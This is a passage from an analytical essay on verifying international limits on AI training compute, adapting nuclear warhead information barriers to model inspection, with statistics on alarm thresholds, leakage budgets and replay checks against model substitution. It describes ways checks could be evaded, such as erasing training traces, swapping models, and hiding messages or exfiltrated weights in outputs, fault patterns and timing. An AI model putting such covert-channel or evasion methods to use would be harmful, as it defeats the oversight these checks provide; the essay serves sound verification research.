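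After 2010 the teams extended the barrier to plutonium. In autumn 2012 they tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. The samples each contained hundreds of grams of plutonium, with a range of isotopic ratios. The teams then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognized standard samples of plutonium.

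These tests could in principle show how often the barrier fails a compliant item and how often it passes a violating one, which is what a treaty negotiator would most like to know. Norway and the United Kingdom write that they used the results to evaluate the false positive and false negative rates expected in a laboratory, but their paper gives no figures, and none seem to have appeared since. Without them, an outsider can't calculate how much a green light should raise confidence that an item is compliant.

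By 2015 the barrier could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments said they still had to learn how to interpret its result for an unknown item at a working facility. None of the tests they describe used an actual warhead. They stressed that the barrier was a research tool for studying how two parties can build and keep confidence in shared equipment, and that several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection.

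### The Norwegian reanalysis

The project published its algorithm so that other scientists could check it. One of the first critics was an insider, Ole Reistad, who had presented the project's goals to NPT delegates in 2009. Ten years later, he and three colleagues re-examined the gamma-ray data collected during the barrier's development. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) reports a few discrepancies in how the software fits peaks and examines how other radioactive sources, including any placed there deliberately, could degrade the result. They also conclude that the software's designers paid too little attention to background radiation.

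These results were preliminary, and they concern the accuracy of the method rather than any leak of information. In the formula above, subtracting too little background from the plutonium-239 peak makes A₂₃₉, and therefore the ratio, too large. A small error makes no difference to an item far above the threshold, but it could turn a red light green for an item just below it. In an ordinary laboratory, a physicist would see that the fitted curve missed the data, but the barrier deliberately hides the curve from the inspectors.

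Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) reported somewhat more encouraging results in a follow-up, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*. They ran the UK–Norway algorithm on measurements of used reactor fuel and compared its output with that of PC-FRAM, an established program for analyzing plutonium. The two agreed well overall, though other radioactive material in the fuel again caused some discrepancies. Used fuel is a demanding test because it contains so many other isotopes, but it differs from a sealed warhead.

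As Mykkeltveit explains, an attribute measurement can only show that an item is consistent with a nuclear weapon, even if the barrier is perfectly accurate. It can't identify the item as the declared weapon (the initialization problem). For example, a lump of weapons-grade plutonium in a can would pass a ratio test. An AWE study of warhead verification came to a similar conclusion. Because there are many warhead designs and states are unwilling to disclose them fully, AWE did not expect radiation measurements alone to be robust enough, but thought they could support a judgment based on several kinds of technical and administrative evidence.

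### Attributes and templates

The UK–Norway barrier checks an attribute, while the alternative is to check against a template. The two sides first measure an item both accept as genuine and store its radiation signature where neither can read or alter it alone. They then compare later items with the stored signature, and the barrier shows only whether they match.

A template can identify a particular type of warhead, which an attribute can't, and it doesn't require negotiating thresholds for individual properties. But the stored signature is a secret that someone has to guard for years, and if the first item was a fake, any item that later matches it will be fake too. Physicists have since proposed comparisons in which no instrument records the secret signature, a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

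| System | Developers | What it checks | What inspectors see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK–Norway barrier | British and Norwegian laboratories | Attribute: isotopic ratio of plutonium | Green or red light |
| Trilateral Initiative prototype | United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Attributes: presence, isotopic ratio and minimum mass of plutonium | Pass or fail |
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Template: detailed gamma-ray spectrum | Match or no match |
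| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | Template: coarse gamma-ray spectrum | Match or no match |
| US–UK neutron system | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested with Britain | Attribute: mass of plutonium | Mass above or below a threshold |

CIVET and TRIS are American template systems that predate the UK–Norway work. CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) uses a germanium detector and a purpose-built computer without permanent memory, so switching it off erases the secret data. TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) uses a cheaper detector that blurs the fine detail in the spectrum. The blurred signature can still distinguish one type of item from another, but it contains less secret information that someone could steal.

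The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chose to check attributes in the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programs. Their experts reviewed every available measurement method and concluded that each could expose weapons secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They agreed that a container would pass if it held plutonium, if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was 0.1 or less (the ten-to-one threshold in the earlier example), and if the mass exceeded a minimum set for each facility. They decided not to check whether the material came from warheads because they considered the risks to security and nonproliferation too high.

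The experts developed and demonstrated a prototype, but two problems were still open when the initiative ended. The first was how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the states might need 18 months to review it, so the experts preferred to have the states build several copies and let the agency take one away to examine. The second was how to resolve an anomaly when an item failed, and what the failure would mean for the rest of the stockpile. Because a state whose model fails is bound to blame the equipment, an AI agreement would need to settle how to handle failures before the first inspection.

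American laboratories continued to develop attribute systems. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) describes one that combined gamma-ray and neutron detectors. Both types can generate classified information, so the design puts them behind the barrier.

The best-documented performance figures come from the later US–UK neutron system. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2018) explains how it estimates mass with a commercial neutron counter. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously, releasing neutrons in bursts, so they reach the counter closer together than they would by chance. The software uses the total count and the excess of closely spaced neutrons to estimate how many neutrons the plutonium-240 itself emits. Each gram emits about 1,023 neutrons a second, so a source emitting 25,600 a second contains about 25 grams of plutonium-240.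 In weapons-grade material, this corresponds to roughly 500 grams of plutonium in total, though confirming the total also requires a gamma-ray measurement of the isotopes.

In full barrier mode, the screen shows only whether the mass is above or below the threshold. When the developers first used the system, in an exercise in England in 2011, they also displayed two plots without numbers on the axes to reassure users that the instrument was working. Kerr and colleagues note that a future version could drop the plots if they revealed too much. Inspectors would then have less reason to trust the result.

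In 2013 measurements, the system overestimated the mass by 30 percent, and the developers had not identified the cause. With a threshold of 25 grams of plutonium-240, an instrument with this bias would pass anything above about 19 grams. The bias was the same at every distance, so rescaling corrected it and gave an average of 106 grams, with a standard deviation of 10, for a true mass of 105. Tests in 2014 again gave slightly high readings. Most of that error would be explained if the detector caught 0.7 percent of the neutrons rather than the 0.6 percent the software assumed. The developers could find these errors because they knew the true masses and could see the data, but inspectors would see only a pass/fail screen and would not know the true mass.

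Much work remained after the demonstration succeeded. The developers had not yet addressed authentication or certification, and the computer still kept a file of the measurement data. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration was of the speed, accuracy and simplicity of a system built from commercial equipment.

### From warheads to models

Parts of this approach would transfer to AI fairly directly. In the scenario of the undeclared training run, the two states would agree on the attribute (training compute of 10^26 FLOP or less) before anyone loaded the weights. Engineers from both sides would design the equipment together, and its output would be a green or red lamp that neither side could change afterwards. The agreement would also have to define the attribute precisely, including whether reinforcement learning counts toward the limit. The UK government describes the barrier's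 task as checking an item against the host's declaration, and Mykkeltveit points out that a barrier can't apply a mass threshold if the host hasn't indicated the mass.

A limit on compute, however, reverses the test. The warhead barriers test for enough plutonium, so a state that shields the container or weakens the signal risks a red light. An AI barrier would test for too much computation, so if the software misses traces of training, or the state has erased them, the estimate will be too low and the light will turn green. The barrier should therefore give a pass only when it finds positive evidence of a smaller training run, such as training records consistent with the weights, and otherwise give a fail or no result.

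An information barrier is harder to apply to AI models because training compute has no signature like plutonium's. No government can change the half-life of plutonium-239, and laboratories can test a detector on standard samples that both sides accept. Examiners still have no validated method for estimating training compute and no certified reference models to test one on. Publishing the UK–Norway algorithm let Norwegian scientists find its weaknesses without giving anyone the power to alter an isotope. Publishing a forensic test would be riskier, because a violator can edit a model's weights and would learn which traces to remove.

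Template matching is probably the stronger option for models. A hash can show that two files are identical, and the ancestry test by Zhu and colleagues can identify a fine-tuned descendant. No radiation template can show that two warheads are identical. A barrier that tested whether a model descends from the declared one would rest on much better evidence than one that estimated compute, though it would still depend on the declared model being genuine.

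The software would be far harder to check than the UK–Norway analysis, which is simple enough to write twice, once in assembly code, and to run on a battery-powered unit. At 16 bits per parameter, the 400 billion active parameters in the scenario would take up 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a mixture-of-experts model would need more. Running such a model takes drivers, compilers and numerical libraries that no team could rewrite in assembly and read line by line. A small program that compares the final estimate with the limit might still be kept simple, but most opportunities for cheating would be in the software that produces the estimate.

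The consequences of a leak differ even more. The nuclear barrier briefly holds a spectrum, then deletes it, and never contains the warhead. Someone who stole the spectrum would learn part of a design and would still need plutonium and a weapons factory. The AI barrier has to contain the weights themselves. An 800-gigabyte weights file fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one can confirm that a thief has deleted every copy. Norway also had a legal duty not to learn warhead secrets and no weapons program that could use them, whereas a rival AI power could use stolen weights the same day.

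## What a limited report can say, and how much it gives away

The UK–Norway barrier could show inspectors only a green or a red light. The parties to an AI agreement could choose a different form of answer, and their choice would affect both how much the inspecting state learns about compliance and how much a competitor learns about the model.

### Five forms of answer

Suppose that the examiners have finished with the suspicious model in the scenario, where the limit is 10^26 FLOP. They could release any of these sentences:

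| Form | Sentence released | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail | "Pass: the examination did not detect a breach of the 10^26 FLOP limit." | A very large breach is unlikely, but a small one is possible |
| Pass/fail/inconclusive | "Inconclusive: the evidence establishes neither compliance with the 10^26 FLOP limit nor a breach of it." | The examiners need other evidence, such as training records |
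| One-sided bound | "Training compute was above 10^26 FLOP, with 99 percent confidence." | There is strong evidence of a breach, of unknown size |
| Broad band | "Training compute was between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, with 95 percent confidence." | There is strong evidence of a breach, probably no more than a hundredfold |
| Pointer | "The training records with fingerprints 4f2a… and 9c07… do not match the weights." | The inspecting state knows which records to ask about but not what they contain |

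A pass/fail report does not show where the examiners placed the burden of proof. They could pass every model unless they have strong evidence of a breach, which protects honest makers, or fail every model unless they have strong evidence of compliance, which protects the inspecting state. Adding an "inconclusive" result lets them require strong evidence for both a pass and a fail, but many models may then be reported as inconclusive.

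The pointer comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. In this design, the inspecting state receives hashes of the activity on the examined state's computers and can later challenge a random sample of them. The answer might contain only the challenged hashes if everything is in order, but otherwise it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The examined state couldn't then substitute a cleaner record. But a pointer only works for records that someone has already hashed, and a hidden training run would have no such records. In the scenario, the pointer could only expose a flaw in records that the examined state hands over in its own defense.

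### Where to set the alarm

Nobody has a validated method for estimating training compute from weights, so the figures that follow are only an illustration. Suppose the examiners had a method whose estimates, on a logarithmic scale, followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the true value, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. About two-thirds of the estimates would then fall between half and twice the true value.

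The parties agree that a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP should fail no more than 1 percent of the time. On a bell curve, 1 percent of results lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the center, so the examiners should set the alarm level at

10^26 × 2^2.33 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

If a model used r times the permitted compute, its chance of failing is

P(fail) = Φ(log₂ r − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For a tenfold breach, log₂ 10 is 3.32, and the test catches it about 84 percent of the time. It catches a threefold breach only about 23 percent of the time.

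These rates depend heavily on the accuracy of the method. The false-alarm rate in each row of this table is 1 percent for a model at the limit:

| One standard deviation | Alarm level (FLOP) | Threefold breaches caught | Tenfold breaches caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A factor of 1.5 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| A factor of 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 23% | 84% |
| A factor of 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 9% | 41% |

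Both sides agree on the alarm level in advance, so a state that planned to cheat would know it and would prefer a threefold breach to a tenfold one. With a factor-of-two method, the limit that deters cheating is therefore closer to 5 × 10^26 FLOP than to 10^26. To prevent hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP, the states should probably set the limit at 10^25, so that such a run is a tenfold breach.

They could also accept more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm level drops to about 3.1 × 10^26, and the test catches 95 percent of tenfold breaches and 48 percent of threefold ones. But each fail is then weaker evidence of a breach.

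### What a fail and a pass are worth

The chance that a fail is correct also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose that inspectors examine 10,000 models over the life of an agreement, that 2 percent are tenfold breaches, and that the rest are exactly at the limit. With the original alarm level, the test fails 168 of the 200 violators and 98 of the 9,800 compliant models, so 168 of the 266 fails, or about 63 percent, are correct.

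A fail in this test is the same finding as the bounded claim "above 10^26 FLOP, with 99 percent confidence", because both require an estimate above 5 × 10^26. The 99 percent means that a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP would fail only 1 percent of the time. The probability that a model that fails did exceed the limit is 63 percent in this example. A minister who mistook the 99 percent for that probability might accuse another government on much weaker evidence than she thought she had.

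It is pessimistic to assume that every compliant model used all the permitted compute, though makers do have a reason to train up to the limit. If the compliant models had used half the permitted compute, only about four of them would fail the test, and more than 97 percent of the models that failed would be actual violators. Negotiators could get much of this benefit by persuading makers to leave a margin below the limit.

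A pass seems far more reliable mainly because violators were rare to begin with. Only 32 of the 9,734 models that pass, or 0.3 percent, are violators. But in the scenario, the examination takes place because one member already suspects a breach. If the chance of a tenfold breach was 50 percent beforehand, a pass reduces it to 14 percent. If the suspected breach is threefold, a pass reduces the chance only from 50 to 44 percent, which hardly justifies an inspection.

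The same weakness appears when the pass is restated as an upper bound on training compute. The highest estimate that still passes is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a true value five times higher would produce an estimate that low 1 percent of the time. A pass alone therefore supports, at 99 percent confidence, only the claim that training compute was below 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 25 times the limit.

All of this assumes that errors are random. If a violator erases enough traces of training to lower the estimate by a factor of five, a tenfold breach looks like a twofold one, and the test detects it about 9 percent of the time.

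### Repeating a disputed test

The obvious response to a doubtful fail is to repeat the test. *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* (MacArthur and Whiteson, 1998), a Los Alamos paper for a workshop of the Trilateral Initiative, lists a protocol for remeasurement and a way to correct errors without revealing classified data. It also allows the equipment to archive some classified data in a form that the inspectors cannot read and the host cannot alter. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) allows the archive to hold only unclassified output. This is safer for the host, but without the classified data, the only way to check a disputed result is to measure the item again.

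Repeating the test helps if errors are independent across tests. If a model had to fail twice to be flagged, false alarms would drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the test would still catch 71 percent of tenfold breaches. The opposite rule, which lets a state demand retests and keep the first pass, would badly weaken the test. A state in tenfold breach would pass 41 percent of the time if it had three attempts.

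A second measurement of a warhead provides some new evidence because radioactive decay is random. A weight file doesn't change, so running the same software on it again should give the same estimate, errors included. Retesting a model is therefore useful mainly for finding equipment faults, unless the examiners use a different method or obtain new records.

Faults are hard to interpret in any case. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't by itself show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a software mistake. If states can always blame a malfunction, the test won't deter cheating, but if they treat every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on an investigation procedure to attribute each alarm to error or malice.

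### Bounds and bands

The examiners can build the three-way answer from two one-sided bounds. They announce a fail if they are 99 percent confident that compute was above 10^26 FLOP, and a pass if they are 99 percent confident that it was below. With the factor-of-two method, a fail requires an estimate above 5 × 10^26, a pass requires one below 2 × 10^25, and anything in between is inconclusive.

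A pass would now be strong evidence of compliance, but few makers near the limit would get one. A model trained with a tenth of the permitted compute would pass 84 percent of the time, and a model exactly at the limit would be inconclusive 98 percent of the time. To be 99 percent sure of a pass, a maker would have to stay below about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or one twenty-fifth of the limit. For models near the limit, verification would therefore depend mainly on the training records demanded after an inconclusive result.

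The same lack of precision limits bands. This method cannot support the earlier example of a bounded claim, "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with 95 percent confidence". A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or a factor of 3.9, on each side of the estimate, so its ends differ by a factor of 15. A band that spans a factor of ten gives only about 90 percent confidence even if the estimate falls exactly in the middle. A band that spans a factor of 100 is wide enough for some estimates. The claim "between 10^26 and 10^28", for instance, requires an estimate between about 3.9 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^27.

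Even a band this wide gives the inspecting state some idea of how serious a breach is, and it reveals very little to a competitor. If the competitor knows that the model has 400 billion active parameters, a band from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP places the training data between 0.4 and 42 trillion tokens, a range it could have guessed without the report.

Checking records produces a different kind of bound, one that doesn't depend on estimating compute at all. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability that they find at least one false record is

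P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

assuming that each check always detects a false record. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks without a single failure support the claim that no more than about 1 percent of the records are false, with 95 percent confidence. About 3,000 checks bring this down to 0.1 percent. The total number of records doesn't matter, so the inspection costs no more checks for an enormous training run than for a small one. However, the bound covers only the records that the state has submitted, and a state could leave out an entire run.

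### Counting the bits

Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* measures how much an answer gives away by how much it raises an attacker's chance of guessing a secret correctly in one try. If the secret is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, that chance starts at 1 in 1,024. A yes/no answer tells the attacker which of two groups contains the secret, and the chance, averaged over the two answers, rises to 2 in 1,024. Each doubling counts as one bit of leakage.

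More generally, consider a deterministic test, one that always gives the same answer for the same input. If it has k possible answers, then

leakage ≤ log₂ k bits

with equality when all values of the secret are equally likely beforehand. (The technical name for this measure is min-entropy leakage.) A pass/fail result therefore leaks at most 1 bit, and a three-way result at most 1.6. If the examiners choose among three agreed bands and "no band", the ceiling is 2 bits.

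The number of lamps also affects how much a report gives away. Whiteson and MacArthur specified a system that compared six attributes of plutonium, including its age and the symmetry of its shape, with agreed thresholds. Six separate lamps can show 64 patterns, or 6 bits. A single lamp that turns green only if all six attributes pass leaks 1 bit, but after a red light the inspectors wouldn't know which attribute to ask about.

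A one-sided bound can leak much more than it appears to. If the limit is always 10^26 FLOP, the claim leaks 1 bit. But suppose the examiners report the highest limit their evidence supports, such as "above 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with 99 percent confidence". Anyone who knows the method can multiply by five to recover the estimate, 8 × 10^26, so the bound gives away as much as the estimate itself. With two significant figures, there are 360 possible limits between 10^24 and 10^28, so the claim can leak up to about 8.5 bits.

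Of the five forms, pointers can leak the most information. A pointer to one record in a million, or to none, can leak about 20 bits, and an answer that can name any combination of records can leak up to a million bits. If several records are suspicious, a rigged machine could hide a message in its choice of which to name. Requiring it to always name the earliest one would prevent this. The examined state should also be careful about labels. In Cankaya's design, it may publish a list describing which hashes belong to, say, a file download, and the pointer would then reveal what kind of data was at fault.

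Another of Smith's examples applies to reports that add detail only after a fail. A program reveals a whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. By the usual measure, Shannon entropy, about seven-eighths of the secret stays safe, because the measure averages the cases where an attacker learns everything with those where he learns almost nothing. An examined state would be wise to count the leak from the most detailed answer it might receive rather than the typical one.

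### Why the questions must be fixed beforehand

The ceiling of log₂ k applies to one question. If the inspecting state can keep asking and can choose each threshold in light of the last answer, it can find a secret number very quickly. Suppose that a model's true training compute is 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, that a rival knows only that it lies between 10^24 and 10^28, and that the answers contain no errors. Each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale:

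| Question: is compute above... | Answer | Remaining range (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26? | Yes | 10^26 to 10^28 |
| 10^27? | No | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| 3.16 × 10^26? | No | 10^26 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 1.78 × 10^26? | Yes | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 2.37 × 10^26? | Yes | 2.37 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 2.74 × 10^26? | Yes | 2.74 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 2.94 × 10^26? | Yes | 2.94 to 3.16 × 10^26 |

After seven answers, the ends of the range differ by only 7.5 percent, so the rival knows nearly as much as it would from the exact figure. If it also knows that the model has 400 billion active parameters, it can place the training data between about 123 and 132 trillion tokens.

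Measurement error offers less protection than it might seem to. If the machine gives the same estimate every time, the inspecting state can recover that estimate with seven questions, and it is within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the machine adds random noise to each run, the inspecting state can repeat one question many times and use the share of fails to work out roughly how far the true value is from the threshold.

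Some questions are much safer to repeat than others. Smith compares password checks, which test whether a guess is exactly right, with tests of whether the secret is larger or smaller than a guess. One test of either kind leaks 1 bit, but seven password checks can distinguish only eight possibilities, while seven larger-or-smaller tests can distinguish 128. Asking whether the suspicious model descends from a particular declared model is more like a password check, at least if it can have only one ancestor on the list of declared models. Asking whether its compute exceeded a threshold is a larger-or-smaller test. An agreement could therefore allow several questions about ancestry but only one about compute, with the threshold written into the text.

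A budget should also set the total number of questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) suggests about 40 questions per session with four possible answers each, which caps the leak at 80 bits. This protects the weights very well. At 16 bits per parameter, the 400 billion active parameters alone contain 6.4 trillion bits, so copying them would take 80 billion sessions. But 80 bits is enough to narrow down 11 numbers as precisely as the seven questions narrowed down training compute. A rival that could choose its questions might need only some of the 40 to find out the learning rate, the token count and the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

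The budget also must not reset with each session. Inspectors could learn a 256-bit encryption key, one of the secrets Rowstron wants to protect, by asking 256 yes/no questions, which would take seven sessions of 40. An agreement between states should probably set one budget per model, covering every inspection and every participating state, because allies can pool their answers.

### Bits that are worth more than others

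A budget in bits treats all questions alike, but some answers are more useful to a competitor than others. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify how much an attacker gains from each possible guess. This can include gains from a guess that is close to the secret, or that gets only one part or property of it right. Leakage then depends on how much the answer increases the attacker's expected gain.

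Suppose a competitor must choose between two training methods. It believes that the other maker tried both and kept the one that worked, but it does not know which. A wrong choice would waste a $430 million run, as in the earlier example, so choosing at random carries an expected loss of $215 million. A one-bit answer to the question "Did the maker use method A?" would eliminate this loss. The last binary digit of the number of training steps is also one bit, but it has no value to anyone.

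For this reason, the examined state's engineers should review the wording of every question, even if the answer is only a yes or a no. "Did training compute exceed 10^26 FLOP?" is fairly safe to answer. The answer to "Did reinforcement learning account for more than half of training compute?" might show competitors where to invest, but a treaty that limited reinforcement learning separately from the rest of training would require a similar question. Answering a question about distillation could be just as damaging, since a yes would invite claims of copying.

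Some secrets can be disclosed with little harm. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from their exercises that states should ask why a piece of information is classified, since disclosing some classified information could help an inspection. Their example was details of a site's physical protection, which a host could disclose if it compensated with other security arrangements. A maker might similarly decide that its tokenizer is not very sensitive and use the bits it saves on harder questions.

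### Refusals, faults and delays

If the examined state may refuse questions, its refusals also reveal information. Suppose compliant states refuse a question 5 percent of the time and violators refuse half the time. A refusal then raises the other side's estimate of the probability of a breach from 2 percent to 17 percent. Refusing one question out of ten also shows competitors where the secret is. States can avoid much of this by raising their objections during the negotiations, when a question can be struck from the list for every model at once.

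Equipment faults are harder to eliminate by negotiation. In Cankaya's design, the outputs of several computers must match before any result leaves the sealed area. A compromised computer with access to the secrets could be programmed to give a wrong answer, so that the outputs don't match and no result is released. The inspecting state would notice the missing result, and Cankaya counts each such event as a leak of one bit. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on a tolerable fault rate and investigate if the machine exceeded it.

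The timing of a fault can carry a message too. Suppose a machine performs 100 tests and is allowed to fail up to three of them. There are 166,751 ways to choose which tests fail, so the pattern could carry about 17 bits. Allowing no faults would close this channel, but real equipment breaks down. An honest machine that fails 1 percent of tests will have more than three faults in 100 tests about 2 percent of the time, and a stricter limit would lead to many more needless investigations. Releasing one combined answer for all 100 tests helps, because an observer can no longer see which of them failed.

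The time a machine takes to report can leak more than the answer itself. Larger models generally take longer to analyze, so a machine that reports as soon as it finishes reveals something about the model's size. If observers can distinguish 60 finishing times, a pass/fail report has 120 possible combinations of answer and time, and can leak up to 6.9 bits. The remedy is to release every answer after the same interval, which must be long enough for the slowest permitted analysis. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes but did not build this into the prototype. Cankaya would release results in batches or at random times. Cankaya also keeps timestamps out of the monitoring devices' output, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message.

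Each of these events should count against the same budget as the questions. Cankaya does not say how large a leak from failures and retries would be acceptable, but warns that even a few bits could matter when the machine leaking them has handled weights and customer data.

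## Running the analysis on computers that rivals do not trust

The answer can be no more reliable than the file the examiners analyzed and the machine they used, however carefully the two sides word the question.

### Checking that the file is the right one

The initialization problem for AI models is that the examined state could submit a smaller model, trained well below the limit, and keep using the larger one. A hash alone would not reveal the substitution.

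AI inspectors do have one advantage over nuclear ones. A warhead in storage does nothing they could compare with the contents of the container, but a deployed model produces text all day, and the text depends on the weights. The inspectors can therefore test whether the submitted weights reproduce what the deployed system wrote:

1. The examined state computes a hash of the weights and gives it to the inspecting state.
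2. The inspecting state collects outputs of the deployed system, or hashes of them.
3. It picks some of these outputs at random.
4. For each one, the examined state gives the prompt, the settings and the random seed to a computer that also holds the weights. The computer checks the weights against the hash.
5. The computer runs the model on the same prompt and compares the result with the recorded output.

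The examined state must not know in advance which outputs the inspectors will pick, or it could answer just those prompts with the substitute.

If the state uses a different model for everything, a single sampled output should expose it. Larger samples matter when the state uses the submitted model for most requests and the hidden one for a few. The formula for catching false records, 1 − (1 − p)^n, applies here too, with p as the share of outputs that came from the hidden model and n as the number of outputs checked. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) works through a case where p is 0.1 percent and n is 3,200. The probability of catching at least one output from the hidden model is then 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96 percent.

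This would not take much hardware. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Three server processors could do that in a day, but it would take about 30 if they also had to imitate the arithmetic of the original chips. The scenario's model is four times as large, so it would need perhaps 110 processors, including for the imitation.

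Collecting the outputs may be harder than replaying them. If the model serves the public, inspectors can send prompts from ordinary customer accounts, and the examined state would struggle to tell those prompts apart from its other traffic. If the state uses the model only internally, someone has to record the traffic inside its data center. If the model runs at a site the inspectors don't know about, they have no outputs to compare. In the scenario, a suspicious model has turned up somewhere, so outsiders may already hold some of its outputs. They would be wise to save these, along with the prompts, before voicing any suspicion.

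### Replaying a model despite numerical noise

Step 5 assumes that the same weights, prompt and seed give the same text, but often they do not. Computers round after each addition, so a + (b + c) can differ slightly from (a + b) + c, and a chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through a large Qwen3 model set to always choose the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs. A state that had swapped its model could blame any mismatch on rounding.

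Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how large each mismatch is. Many systems choose the next token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If both sides use the same seed, the noise is identical and only the scores can differ. Let a be the token that the replay prefers and b the token in the record. The size of the mismatch is

δ = (ℓ_a + T·g_a) − (ℓ_b + T·g_b)

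where ℓ is the model's score for a token, g the shared noise and T the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding produces a few small mismatches where two tokens were nearly tied, while a different model produces larger and more frequent ones.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Within 300 tokens, the length of a short answer, the method distinguished the original model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. A compressed copy closely resembles the original, so a different model should be easier to detect, but the main tests covered only compression and wrong settings, not the substitution of a different model.

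The test becomes weaker if the inspectors replay the outputs on different equipment. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the effect of a small change in sampling temperature could not be distinguished from the differences between two kinds of Nvidia chips. One widely used software package deviated so much from the reference, even when nothing was wrong, that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their baseline for that model. Two states would have to negotiate how much deviation to accept as normal, and the examined state would have a reason to argue for a generous limit.

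A faster variant compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But it would be a poor defense against substitution because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, such records show that a model could have processed a text but not that the model wrote it. The examined state could run the hidden model's text through the substitute and submit valid records.

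Any tolerance for noise also leaves room for hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls a server and smuggles the model's weights out inside ordinary responses. Its checks, tested on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, limit how much data the attacker can hide. Cankaya notes that statistical checks like these can't prevent hidden messages entirely.

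Cankaya proposes reproducing the rounding exactly instead. Most of the apparent random noise can be predicted from five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chip was handling together. With all five fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found much the same with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs were identical, but changing the number of inputs or the type of processor shifted the results, usually by about one part in ten million.

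Only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, so that is the only extra integer the operator has to log at each step. Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspecting state wouldn't need the same chips. In a test on the attention layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all 71 million intermediate values exactly matched those from the real chip. If the imitation is exact, the examined state can't blame a discrepancy on rounding.

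The imitation software does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which Cankaya says include most frontier models. These models did give identical results in repeated runs on the same hardware, and Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. Training is a bigger gap, because the experiments covered only finished models producing text, and training uses more operations whose order can vary. Cankaya has not demonstrated a method that examiners could use to check training records by repeating some of the training steps.

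### Why one computer cannot easily satisfy both sides

Replay and forensic analysis both require a computer that holds the complete weights, and whichever side supplies it, the other will have reason to distrust it. Measures that help with authentication tend to hinder certification, and vice versa. The inspecting state could authenticate the machine better if it could watch intermediate results, install its own software at the last minute, or take the machine home afterwards, but each of these would also give it a chance to steal the weights. The examined state could certify the machine better by sealing it, limiting its output to one lamp, and destroying it after use, but destroying the machine would also destroy any evidence of tampering.

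The two sides also cannot settle the matter by inspecting the chips. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

### Chips that keep secrets from their owners

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a statement identifying the program it is running. The inspecting state could check this signature when it receives the answer. Commercial confidential computing relies on TEEs, and the H100 offers one.

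Both states would have to trust the manufacturer and the government that has power over it. Cankaya thinks rivals would be unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, let alone its own.

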